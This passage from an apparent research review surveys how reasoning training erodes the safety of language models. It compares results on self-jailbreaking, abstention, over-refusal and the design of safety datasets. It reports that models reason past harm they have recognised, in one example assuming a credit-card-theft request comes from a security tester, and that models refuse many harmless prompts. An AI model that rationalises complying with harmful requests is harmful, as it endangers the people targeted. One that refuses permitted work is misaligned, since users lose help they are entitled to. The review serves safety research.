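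The models varied widely around that average. After fine-tuning that involved no reasoning, harmful answers fell in six models but rose by 7 points in Mistral-7B and 13 in Mixtral, which was most of the damage in those two. The model-by-model comparison is more convincing, because the math questions did more harm than the copying questions in all eight models, by 3 to 11 points. The text of the problems therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the difference could still come from the amount of training, since the copied answers were single short sentences and probably changed the weights less.

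Yan and colleagues next asked which kind of reasoning does the damage. They had GPT-4o-mini review Qwen3-4B's reasoning and grouped the faults it flagged into three "effort-minimizing" patterns: justifying a first answer without rechecking it, relying on familiar shortcuts, and following only part of the instructions. GPT-4o-mini then edited a set of long GSM8K solutions in two ways, either adding such patterns or removing them, with instructions to keep the final answers. The changes in harmful answers after training, in percentage points, were:

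| | Patterns removed | Patterns added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.69 | +22.17 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.77 | +21.27 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.30 | +7.66 |
| OLMo2-1B | +1.00 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.07 | +21.07 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | −0.65 | +5.73 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.20 | +36.00 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.72 | +4.63 |

Both versions used the same problems and answers and were similar in length, so neither solution length nor mathematical content can explain the difference. Writing style doesn't seem to explain it either. When Yan and colleagues split the data by features such as sentence complexity and word length, a gap of 21 to 29 points remained.

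All eight models got worse, but the results varied. OLMo2-1B's increase was about one answer in 300, and Mixtral became far more harmful even on the cleaned solutions.

The label "effort-minimizing" is also doubtful. The editing instructions called for a "misbehavior style", such as overconfidence or rationalizing after the fact, and the cleaning instructions called for removing hedging and speculation. So models may have learned general carelessness or dishonesty from the edited solutions, not a preference for less effort. In the paper's example of flagged reasoning, the model double-checks whether a cyclist's rest time affects the distance traveled, which is more effort than the problem needs. The comparison also lacks a run on the unedited solutions, so it can't show how much of the usual loss of safety these patterns cause.

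Training on GSM8K raised harmful answers more than training on MATH500 did. Yan and colleagues also suggest from this that harder problems do more damage, but MATH500, which contains competition problems, is the harder of the two. A simpler explanation is that GSM8K has about 15 times as many examples.

Despite these weaknesses, the edited solutions are strong evidence against capacity as the main cause. The same networks learned from solutions to the same problems, and in most networks the style of reasoning in those solutions determined whether safety fell.

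### Reasoning past a recognized harm

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) described a more specific form of the habit. In self-jailbreaking, a model supplies its own excuse for complying with a plain harmful request, without the user writing a jailbreak, which is a prompt meant to get around the model's refusals. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defenses, and then helped.

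Yong and Bach tested nine reasoning models on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. Afterward, they did so 60% to 95% of the time. These rates include mild failures, because an answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail. Between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers came after at least one self-jailbreaking sentence. In over 85% of these cases, the reasoning also stated that the request was harmful or illegal, which fits the earlier finding that harm probes still work after reasoning training.

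Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases in these excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the 1,000 examples used to train s1.1, so the models did not simply copy them. The models seem to have learned a way of dealing with obstacles in science problems and applied it to harmful requests.

In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same name for a broader category and found it more often. On 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a dataset in which many harmful requests are disguised, this category accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analyzed, and for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. It includes cases where a model notices the harm and decides that adding a warning makes it acceptable to answer. These made up more than 55% of the cases in each of five models, while cases where the model reinterpreted the request as innocent made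 up 37% to 41%. So in the most common case, the model recognizes the harm but treats addressing it as one more requirement of the task.

### How much data it takes to correct self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train s1.1-7B, then repeated the training, starting again from the original chat model. The safety examples came from STAR-1, which contains chains of thought about which usage policy a request violates. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and they reported no loss of accuracy on GPQA or MATH500. The same recipe reduced a Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 81.7% to 8.1%.

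This is close to a counterexample to the claim that reasoning training must make a chat model less safe. The new model reasoned about as well as s1.1-7B and gave harmful answers about as rarely as the models that Yong and Bach started from. But Yong and Bach tested only for harmful answers and accuracy and did not test for over-refusal. That matters because Xie and colleagues found that s1.1-7B refused about half of a set of harmless prompts after a separate round of training on STAR-1.

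After training on the 50 examples, about 37% of the model's safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking sentences, but the model refused anyway. Protection was weaker on WildJailbreak, where harmful answers fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. More data of the same kind would probably not help much, since Llama's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 24.6% with 50 examples and 21.4% with the full STAR-1 dataset of 1,000.

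Mao and colleagues took finished reasoning models and tried to correct only the faulty part of their reasoning. They collected 15,000 harmful requests, had the model answer them, and divided each chain of thought into noticing the risk, analyzing it, and deciding how to respond. In their Safety Recomposition method, the model keeps the first part and rewrites the other two. In Safety Backtrack, it keeps the whole chain and adds a self-check that catches the error. They then fine-tuned the model on the results.

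The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. Attack success is an average over five safety tests, and reasoning is an average over GPQA, AIME 2024, MATH500 and HumanEval, a programming test.

| Safety training | Attack success (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.72 | 81.28 |
| Safety Backtrack | 11.48 | 80.78 |
| Safety Recomposition | 11.46 | 79.89 |
| STAR-1 | 16.16 | 79.57 |
| SafeChain | 42.34 | 75.99 |
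| SafeKey | 9.40 | 73.48 |
| R2D | 13.47 | 61.43 |

R2D, which trains the model to reason about safety throughout its answer, lowered the model's reasoning score by nearly 20 points. Safety Backtrack lowered it by only half a point and made the model slightly safer than R2D did. This is what one would expect if a specific habit causes the harm and broad retraining disrupts useful reasoning along with that habit.

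R2D is an extreme comparison, though. STAR-1 lost only 1.7 points on this model, which is hard to distinguish from the losses of the two new methods. The advantage is clearer at 32 billion parameters, where STAR-1 lost 8.8 points and Safety Recomposition lost 0.9. Even there, the cause is uncertain. In both new methods the model wrote its own corrections, so some of the benefit may come from training on text that the model was already likely to produce.

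Safety Backtrack normally trains the model only on the self-check and the final answer, and uses the faulty reasoning as context. In a further test, Mao and colleagues trained the model on the faulty reasoning too, and attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.0% to 22.4%. Models evidently learn faulty reasoning from training examples even when every example ends by correcting it.

### Declining questions that have no answer

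If reasoning training teaches models to finish every problem, it should also teach them to stop declining unanswerable questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found this even in math and science. Reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chain of thought, then gave a definite answer. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models were worse at declining than the matching chat models, and thought for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

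Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the role of the reward directly. They trained four models with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also declined less often after training.

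They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by removing or blurring a key fact. Replying "I don't know" to these earned a reward of 1. The table compares the two training runs. The accuracy column averages the five math tests Song and colleagues used.

| | Declined unanswerable word problems (%) | Declined unanswerable factual questions (%) | Math accuracy (%) |
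|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 52.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 53.4 → 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 33.8 → 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 49.4 → 47.2 |

Three of the models learned to decline, and their accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. The smallest model needed 30% of the problems to be unanswerable before it learned to decline, and its accuracy held up at that share. At 50%, accuracy fell by about 10 points in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama.

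Some of this loss comes from the reward. Song and colleagues gave 0 for declining a solvable problem, the same as for a wrong answer. Declining therefore gives a higher expected reward whenever the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's attempt is to be right. If those chances are 10% and 6%, the model maximizes its expected reward by declining, but it loses the problems it would have solved. The data may have added to the loss, since about 13% of the altered problems checked by hand were not properly unanswerable.

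*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving a reward of −1 for declining a solvable problem. In the same example, declining then has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. After training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declined 63.6% of underspecified questions, up from 21.1%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 97.5% to 96.1%. A distilled DeepSeek model declined 52.7% of underspecified questions, up from 18.6%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell by 1.5 points. On 450 harder math problems, both models did very slightly better than before training.

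An instruction alone worked about as well as training. When Gu and colleagues told the original models to check for missing information first, the models declined 65.8% and 52.7% of the underspecified questions. Accuracy fell by 3.5 and 2.7 points, a little more than with training. Since no weights changed, the models must already have been able to decline but were not doing so by default.

A model that declines 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also decline many answerable ones. Song and colleagues did not check this, because all their answerable test questions were math. Gu and colleagues used answerable questions on history, science and medicine as well as math, and their two trained models attempted at least 99% of them overall.

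### Whether the habit spreads to harmful requests

A question with missing information resembles a math problem much more than a harmful request does. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, which found no loss of safety after reinforcement learning on math and code, offers a proof of when this should happen. Let $g(r)$ be the reward for response $r$ and $\beta$ the weight on the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by

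$$w(r)=\exp\big(g(r)/\beta\big)$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $s(r)$ is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, the change in safety on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[s]=\frac{\text{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

with the covariance and the average $\mathbb{E}[w]$ taken over the starting model's responses. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and $\beta$ is 1. If complying earned a reward of 1 and refusing earned 0, the refusal rate would fall to 77%. But a program that checks math answers gives no reward for any response to a harmful request. Every response then has the same weight, the covariance is zero, and the refusal rate stays at 90%.

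The formula treats each prompt separately, but in a real network all prompts share the same weights. It therefore leaves out the effect that the argument from habits claims, in which behavior learned on math carries over to other requests. The experiments are more relevant than the proof, but three of the six models trained with reinforcement learning started from base models without chat and safety training, so they had fewer refusals to lose.

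Yong and Bach did find self-jailbreaking in two models that they list as trained with reinforcement learning alone. But one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, started from a distilled DeepSeek model, so it may have picked up the habit through imitation. Models seem to stop refusing harmful requests more because of the solutions they imitate than because of rewards for finishing.

### When a habit would be a fundamental conflict

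A habit that 50 examples can correct is easy to change, but correcting it can still reduce reasoning accuracy. Training on the 1,000 DirectRefusal examples also changed s1.1-32B's behavior quickly, and the model's reasoning accuracy fell by 31 points. The effect on reasoning has to be measured separately, and the best results here show a loss of between zero and a few points.

Persistence helps with hard problems, so a model that gave up more readily on everything would reason worse. But the conflict is avoidable if the model can tell which prompts to persist on and which to stop on. This is easy for plainly harmful requests. When asked directly, Yong and Bach's reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of the StrongREJECT requests as unsafe. A model that can recognise such requests should be able to refuse them without also giving up on competition mathematics.

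Unanswerable problems are harder to separate from solvable ones, because a model may have to work through most of a problem before it can detect that a fact is missing. At a given level of ability, it will therefore decline some solvable problems or answer some unsolvable ones. But these errors should become less common as the model gets better at reasoning, so they don't support the idea that reasoning and appropriate refusal are opposed.

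Disguised harmful requests are the hardest case. If a harmful prompt and an innocent one look the same to the model, any policy that refuses the first will also refuse the second. This creates a trade-off between safety and over-refusal rather than between safety and reasoning, and it would apply equally to a model that never learned to reason at length.

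## Safety data that does not match the model being trained

Mao and colleagues' models wrote their own corrections, but people or other models wrote the responses in most safety datasets. A model trained to imitate those responses learns to refuse and also to write in an unfamiliar way. If the unfamiliar writing is what lowers accuracy, developers could avoid much of the safety tax by changing who writes the responses.

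For each token in a stored response, SFT adjusts the weights to raise the probability $p$ that the model gives that token. The push on the token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so a token with a 5% probability gets a push 19 times as strong as one with a 95% probability (0.95 versus 0.05). A response in an unfamiliar style contains many low-probability tokens, and because all prompts share the same weights, the resulting changes can also affect how the model writes about mathematics.

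Researchers measure how unexpected a text is with its perplexity. For a response of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, this is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means that the model typically gives each token a probability of one half.

Research outside safety gives the idea some support. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) compares two sources of training data for models that take images as well as text, GPT-4o's reasoning and the model's own. Training on GPT-4o's reasoning, which had the higher perplexity, made sentences expressing the model's earlier knowledge steadily less probable, while training on the model's own reasoning did not.

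### Curated data from a stronger model

In *RealSafe-R1* (April 2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues argued that short refusals create the trade-off because they are inconsistent with the long reasoning that reasoning models produce. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 15,000 refusals with full chains of thought, instructing it to refuse whenever it noticed a clear risk. They then fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's distilled models on these refusals. These models had learned from R1, so its refusals should have resembled their own writing.

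The average score stayed level or rose slightly at every model size. But that average includes TruthfulQA, where all five models gained 3 to 8 points. On the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and programming, the average change ranged from −1.9 to +1.2 points, and the programming score fell in all five models.

The larger problem was over-refusal. The 7B model refused 88.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 8.4%, but still solved 95% of MATH500. None of the training prompts was harmless, so the model had no examples of when to answer.

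*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used far less data. The researchers collected about 41,000 different harmful requests from 18 sources and had GPT-4o sort them into eight categories. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each request after being given the safety policy for its category. GPT-4o scored the answers for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 answers got full marks on all three, and the researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping the categories and sources balanced.

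They trained all the weights of the same five distilled models on these examples, five times over. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Safe answers before | Safe answers after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

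The average loss was 1.1 points. DirectRefusal had lowered s1.1-32B's score by 31 points with the same number of examples and passes, so training on 1,000 refusals does not always cause a large loss. But the learning rates also differed. Wang, Tu and colleagues used 10⁻⁵, a fifth of the rate in the DirectRefusal experiment. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on STAR-1 at the higher rate, its average reasoning score fell from 57.8% to 40.7%.

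Wang, Tu and colleagues also tested whether safety data works better when its format matches the model's. Removing the chains of thought from STAR-1 lowered the distilled 7B model's safety score from 93.3% to 79.2%. The ordinary 7B chat model, which doesn't write long chains of thought, scored higher without them (97.5%) than with them (93.8%). This fits the idea that models learn best from text in their own format, but the comparison covers only safety, not reasoning.

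### Comparing kinds of safety reasoning

Published datasets differ in their prompts, in who wrote the responses and in response length, and they are tested with different training settings, so comparisons between them can't easily separate the effects of these factors. Zhang, Loye and colleagues held more of the factors constant in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025; ACL 2026). They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected six kinds of safe response to the resulting prompts. Each training set had 1,000 of these responses plus 100 harmless questions answered by DeepSeek-R1.

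The table gives averages over the four reasoning models tested, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Attack success covers plain harmful requests and versions of them reworded by two automated methods.

| Safety reasoning | Writer | Length (tokens) | Reasoning (%) | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | – | – | 64.8 | 58.8 | 2.0 |
| No special instruction | DeepSeek-R1 | 566 | 64.0 | 40.8 | 1.9 |
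| RealSafe instruction | DeepSeek-R1 | 435 | 65.1 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Stricter instruction | DeepSeek-R1 | 397 | 62.7 | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Short reasoning | GPT-4o | 155 | 63.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Checklist of harms | GPT-4o | 176 | 64.1 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| No reasoning | Fixed refusal | 17 | 56.0 | 31.5 | 4.8 |

Training on R1's uninstructed answers did little for safety, even though a classifier had judged all of them safe. Zhang, Loye and colleagues traced this to reasoning that rejects the harmful request but considers playing along with its framing, such as a persona requested by the jailbreak. About two-thirds of the filtered examples contained such reasoning. For the 7B model, removing only examples with other flaws made no difference, but removing these examples as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%.

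The reasoning results fit poorly with the mismatch hypothesis. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and its short, tidy chains of thought look little like those of the models trained on them. Yet training on them lowered reasoning scores by about a point or less, much the same as training on R1's. The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write safety data for the 7B model. Its reasoning average stayed between 58.3% and 60.3% whichever model wrote the data, compared with 58.4% before training.

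The learning rate may explain why it mattered so little who wrote the safety data. Zhang, Loye and colleagues chose 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate in the DirectRefusal experiment, and found that higher rates clearly lowered reasoning accuracy and made the models less safe. Small updates may keep a model close to its original behavior even when the training text is unfamiliar. If so, the damage comes from combining mismatched data with large updates, and a developer can reduce it by changing either one.

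Training on responses without any reasoning was the exception, and its effects were inconsistent across models and tests. The 32B model's MATH500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2%, but its programming score rose slightly. Qwen3-14B's programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while its AIME score did not change. The 7B model's average didn't fall. A model that had lost its general ability to reason would probably do worse on every test, so these models may have learned to skip their thinking on some kinds of prompt.

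Adding the 100 harmless questions cut the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless test prompts from as much as 54.7% to between 7% and 12%. Attack success rose from at most 2% to between 4% and 7%, and reasoning hardly changed. The lower refusal rates probably understate over-refusal, because the training questions and the test prompts both came from the XSTest benchmark. Wang, Tu and colleagues got a smaller improvement by adding harmless variants of their own harmful requests. This raised the share of harmless prompts that two models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered their safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

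### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues tested the mismatch hypothesis more directly by keeping the prompts in an existing safety dataset and rewording the responses. In their method, Distribution-Grounded Refinement (DGR), the model about to undergo safety training restates each chain of thought in its own words, then does the same for the final answer.

DGR discards a rewrite and keeps the original text if the rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or contains phrases in which the model comments on the rewriting task instead of doing it. The developer then runs ordinary SFT on the resulting dataset.

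The researchers applied this to s1.1-7B and three datasets, using the same training settings for the original and rewritten versions of each. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safe answers, original (%) | Safe answers, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
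| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting raised the reasoning average by 30.2 points for DirectRefusal, 21.2 for R1-ACT and 3.4 for STAR-1, recovering about 77%, 58% and 20% of the points lost with the original data. All three models still scored 9 to 16 points below where they started, so DGR reduced the loss at this learning rate but did not eliminate it. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal raised the average from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before safety training.

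Some of these gains may come from added reasoning rather than a better match in style. A reasoning model that restates DirectRefusal's one-sentence chain of thought will probably write something longer and more varied, and including more reasoning in refusals can protect accuracy by itself. STAR-1, which already had full chains of thought, gained the least from rewriting.

The scoring may also be unreliable. Xie and colleagues measured the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B chat model at 19.2% on MATH500, while Wang, Tu and colleagues measured what appears to be the same model at 65.2%. If Xie and colleagues' scorer marked correct answers wrong because their format was unexpected, some of the apparent loss and recovery could come from changes in how the model presents its answers.

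### Whether the loss follows the shift

Xie and colleagues then varied the amount of mismatched data by training s1.1-7B on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples. They measured how similar the trained models' MATH500 solutions were to the original model's in wording and meaning. As the number of examples grew, the solutions became less similar and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. In a second experiment, they kept the total at 600 examples and raised the share of rewritten ones from zero to 100%. Similarity mostly recovered, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%.

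The second experiment is good evidence that the wording of the data affects the size of the loss. The correlation with similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured similarity using the model's math solutions after training. A model that starts giving short, wrong solutions will produce text unlike its old correct ones, whatever caused the errors. What looks like the same run, with 600 original examples, gave 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other, so differences of about ten points between single runs are hard to interpret.

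DGR's best result came from QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory. After training on rewritten DirectRefusal data, s1.1-7B averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score, and gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful prompts. Xie and colleagues didn't report how often this model refused harmless requests, so the result isn't a clear counterexample to the claim that making a finished reasoning model safe must weaken its reasoning. Training on the original data with QLoRA left both safety and reasoning almost unchanged, so the rewritten text was much easier for the model to learn from.

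A model can learn to refuse from very little data. Training s1.1-7B on 10 examples from DirectRefusal, R1-ACT or STAR-1 raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, 88.4% and 98.2%, respectively. Xie and colleagues concluded that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

Training on ten examples did not teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that it answered fell from 100% to 52% with DirectRefusal, 44% with R1-ACT and 30% with STAR-1. The full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests, had caused much less over-refusal. All ten examples from R1-ACT happened to be harmful, so the model learned to link its safety phrases with refusal. A useful safety dataset therefore has to be large enough to include both kinds of request, but a larger dataset can also do more damage if its style does not match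 the model's.

### Letting the model write its own refusals

DGR still starts with reasoning from another source. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues had the model being trained write the safety data from scratch. This is difficult because a model that needs safety training often complies with harmful requests, so its natural responses are poor examples.

One solution is refusal steering, in which the model generates its own safety data. The developer makes a frozen copy of the model and puts an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The copy then writes a chain of thought and a refusal. It answers harmless prompts without the instruction. The developer discards any response that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. The harmful prompts in this training data don't include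 the instruction, so the model learns to refuse without it.

Lee and colleagues also tested filtering alone. They sampled five ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this test with probability $0.5^5$, or 3%, while one that it answers safely 99% of the time passes with probability 95%. The remaining prompts are therefore mainly ones that the model already answers safely, and training on this data did not make Qwen3-8B safer.

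With steering, the filter rejected fewer than 5% of the refusals from each Qwen3 model and about 13% from the weakest DeepSeek model.

### The closest safe target

*ThinkSafe* includes a proof of why a model's own safe responses should disturb it least. Let $p$ be the frozen model's distribution over responses to one prompt, and let $\alpha$ be the probability that a response passes the safety filter. Let $p^+$ be the model's filtered distribution, which drops the failing responses and divides the remaining probabilities by $\alpha$. On passing responses, then, $p=\alpha p^+$. For any other distribution $r$ over passing responses, such as a teacher's refusals, substituting this into the KL divergence gives

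$$D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\sum_y r(y)\log\frac{r(y)}{\alpha\,p^+(y)}=-\log\alpha+D_{KL}(r\,\|\,p^+)$$

The first term is unavoidable if the model is to become safe, and it is the same for every writer. The second term is zero only when $r$ equals $p^+$, so the model's own filtered distribution is the closest safe target.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful prompt 60% of the time, refuses with reasons 30% of the time and gives a one-line refusal 10% of the time. Filtering out the compliant responses keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between the two kinds of refusal. A teacher model might give mostly one-line refusals, and a steered copy of the original model might change the ratio slightly.

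| | Original model | Filtered | Steered and filtered | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses with reasons | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.20 |
| One-line refusal | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.58 |

All three targets are perfectly safe, but the teacher's is much further from the original model. Its divergence is 1.58, of which 0.92 is unavoidable and 0.67 comes from the mismatch. Steering adds only 0.04 to the unavoidable part.

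Steering always risks some distortion, so self-generated data isn't guaranteed to beat a teacher's. Let $\lambda$ be the share of harmful prompts, $G_b$ and $G_h$ the teacher's average extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and $H$ the average extra divergence that steering causes. Self-generated data is closer to the original model on average exactly when

$$(1-\lambda)\,G_b+\lambda\,G_h>\lambda H$$

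In the example, $G_h$ is 0.67 and $H$ is 0.04, so the condition holds whatever happens on harmless prompts. It would fail if the teacher wrote almost exactly like the student and the instruction made the student refuse in an unusual way.

The theorem concerns distance rather than accuracy, and *ThinkSafe* states that KL divergence alone does not determine how well the trained model performs. A further result shows that on harmless prompts like those in the training data, accuracy can change by at most $1-\alpha+\sqrt{\delta/2}$, where $\delta$ is the KL divergence between the target and what the model actually learned. For Qwen3-4B, the filter rejected only 0.63% of harmless responses, so $1-\alpha$ is small. But the bound is loose, since a $\delta$ of just 0.02 allows a change of 10 points. It also does not cover competition problems that look unlike the training prompts, so whether reasoning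 survives has to be tested experimentally.

### Results on Qwen3

Lee and colleagues took their prompts from SafeChain, so the two datasets differ almost only in who wrote the answers. Both runs trained for three epochs with LoRA, which may itself have protected reasoning. The reasoning score is the average over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, and the last two columns give the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. All figures are percentages.

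| Qwen3 size | Reasoning before | After SafeChain | After ThinkSafe | Harmful before | Harmful after ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 45.0 | 39.9 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 40.4 |
| 1.7B | 64.9 | 60.9 | 64.4 | 52.7 | 28.7 |
| 4B | 74.5 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 38.2 | 9.6 |
| 8B | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 9.1 |
| 14B | 82.6 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 29.9 | 6.3 |
| 32B | 82.7 | 79.8 | 82.9 | 35.7 | 10.5 |

At five of the six sizes, models trained on their own data scored 3 to 4 points higher on reasoning than those trained on SafeChain's. Three models dropped by up to a point from their starting scores, which is too little to distinguish from noise. Over-refusal stayed low, with every model refusing less than 7% of XSTest's harmless prompts. These results are the strongest evidence so far against the claim that making a finished reasoning model safer must weaken its reasoning, because they cover accuracy,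 harmful answers and over-refusal together.

The apparent gains in the 4B and 8B models are less convincing. Before safety training, both scored about 85% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, barely more than the 1.7B model. STAR-1 and SafeChain raised those scores to 90–93%. Neither dataset teaches arithmetic, so the training more likely changed how the models formatted their answers.

Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard both to filter the training data and to evaluate the trained models, which could have inflated the safety scores. To check this, they filtered the data with a different classifier, WildGuard, and the trained models' Llama Guard scores hardly changed.

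Self-generated data was less effective on DeepSeek's distilled models. They kept their reasoning ability, but the 1.5B model still gave harmful answers to 74% of StrongREJECT prompts. The 8B model gave harmful answers to 3.5% of those prompts with STAR-1 and 26.5% with ThinkSafe, but STAR-1 lowered its reasoning score by 3.2 points and ThinkSafe by 0.1. Self-generated data can only include refusals the model can already produce, and *ThinkSafe* acknowledges that a base model without earlier safety training might need a teacher first.

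Perplexity only partly predicts how much safety training reduces a model's reasoning scores. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's, so STAR-1 was much less like the text the model would produce itself. Yet training on STAR-1 did not lower the model's reasoning average. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, while SafeChain has 40,000 and lowered the same model's average by 4 points. A small amount of unfamiliar text may do little harm when the updates are also small.

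### Swapping data between models

If the loss in reasoning depends on how well the safety data matches the model being trained, data that suits one model should harm the reasoning of another of similar size. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model each produce a dataset by refusal steering, then trained each model on the other's data. Both lost reasoning accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points, compared with half a point when it was trained on its own data.

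The DeepSeek model also reasons less well than Qwen, averaging 53.8% compared with 64.9%, so Qwen might simply have learned worse reasoning from it. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) supports this alternative, reporting that students lost more general ability when they learned from weaker teachers. A 14B Qwen chat model lost 48% to 57% of its general performance after learning from the same DeepSeek 1.5B model.

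A weak teacher can't fully explain the losses. Qwen3-1.7B fell 22.6 points to about 42%, well below the DeepSeek model it was imitating. The DeepSeek model also got worse, although it was learning from a better reasoner. When Lee and colleagues swapped data between Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's 7B model, both of those models got worse too. The swapped datasets contain answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals, so the damage probably comes from imitating another model's reasoning in general, not from learning to refuse.

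Matching the data to the model may not be enough for a very small network. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that training on self-generated text greatly reduces forgetting, but only when the model has enough capacity. Most of its experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the smallest Qwen3 model, so they don't show how much capacity a reasoning model would need.

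ThinkSafe also leaves some mismatch, because it generates its data once, from the starting model, and that text becomes less typical of the model's output as training changes the model. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance of safety and reasoning when the model learns from new responses it generates throughout training than when it learns from a fixed set of its own responses.

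## Training on the model's own outputs

ThinkSafe has a model write its own refusals, but then trains it on a fixed set of texts. These can differ from the model's normal writing because they were written with an instruction in the prompt that won't be there later.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, showed how much this can matter. They collected two sets of 800 correct mathematics answers from DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, one produced unaided and the other with a correct solution in the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on each set.

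| Training data | Typical length (tokens) | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Unaided answers | 12,000 | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution in view | 2,000 | 20.2 | 65.5 |

The same model wrote both sets, and every answer was correct. But a model that can see the solution has little reason to explore or express doubt. In a separate sample of 100 problems, responses written without the solution used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 183 times on average, compared with 9 times for responses written with it. The fine-tuned model learned the confident style even though it didn't have the solution to justify that confidence.

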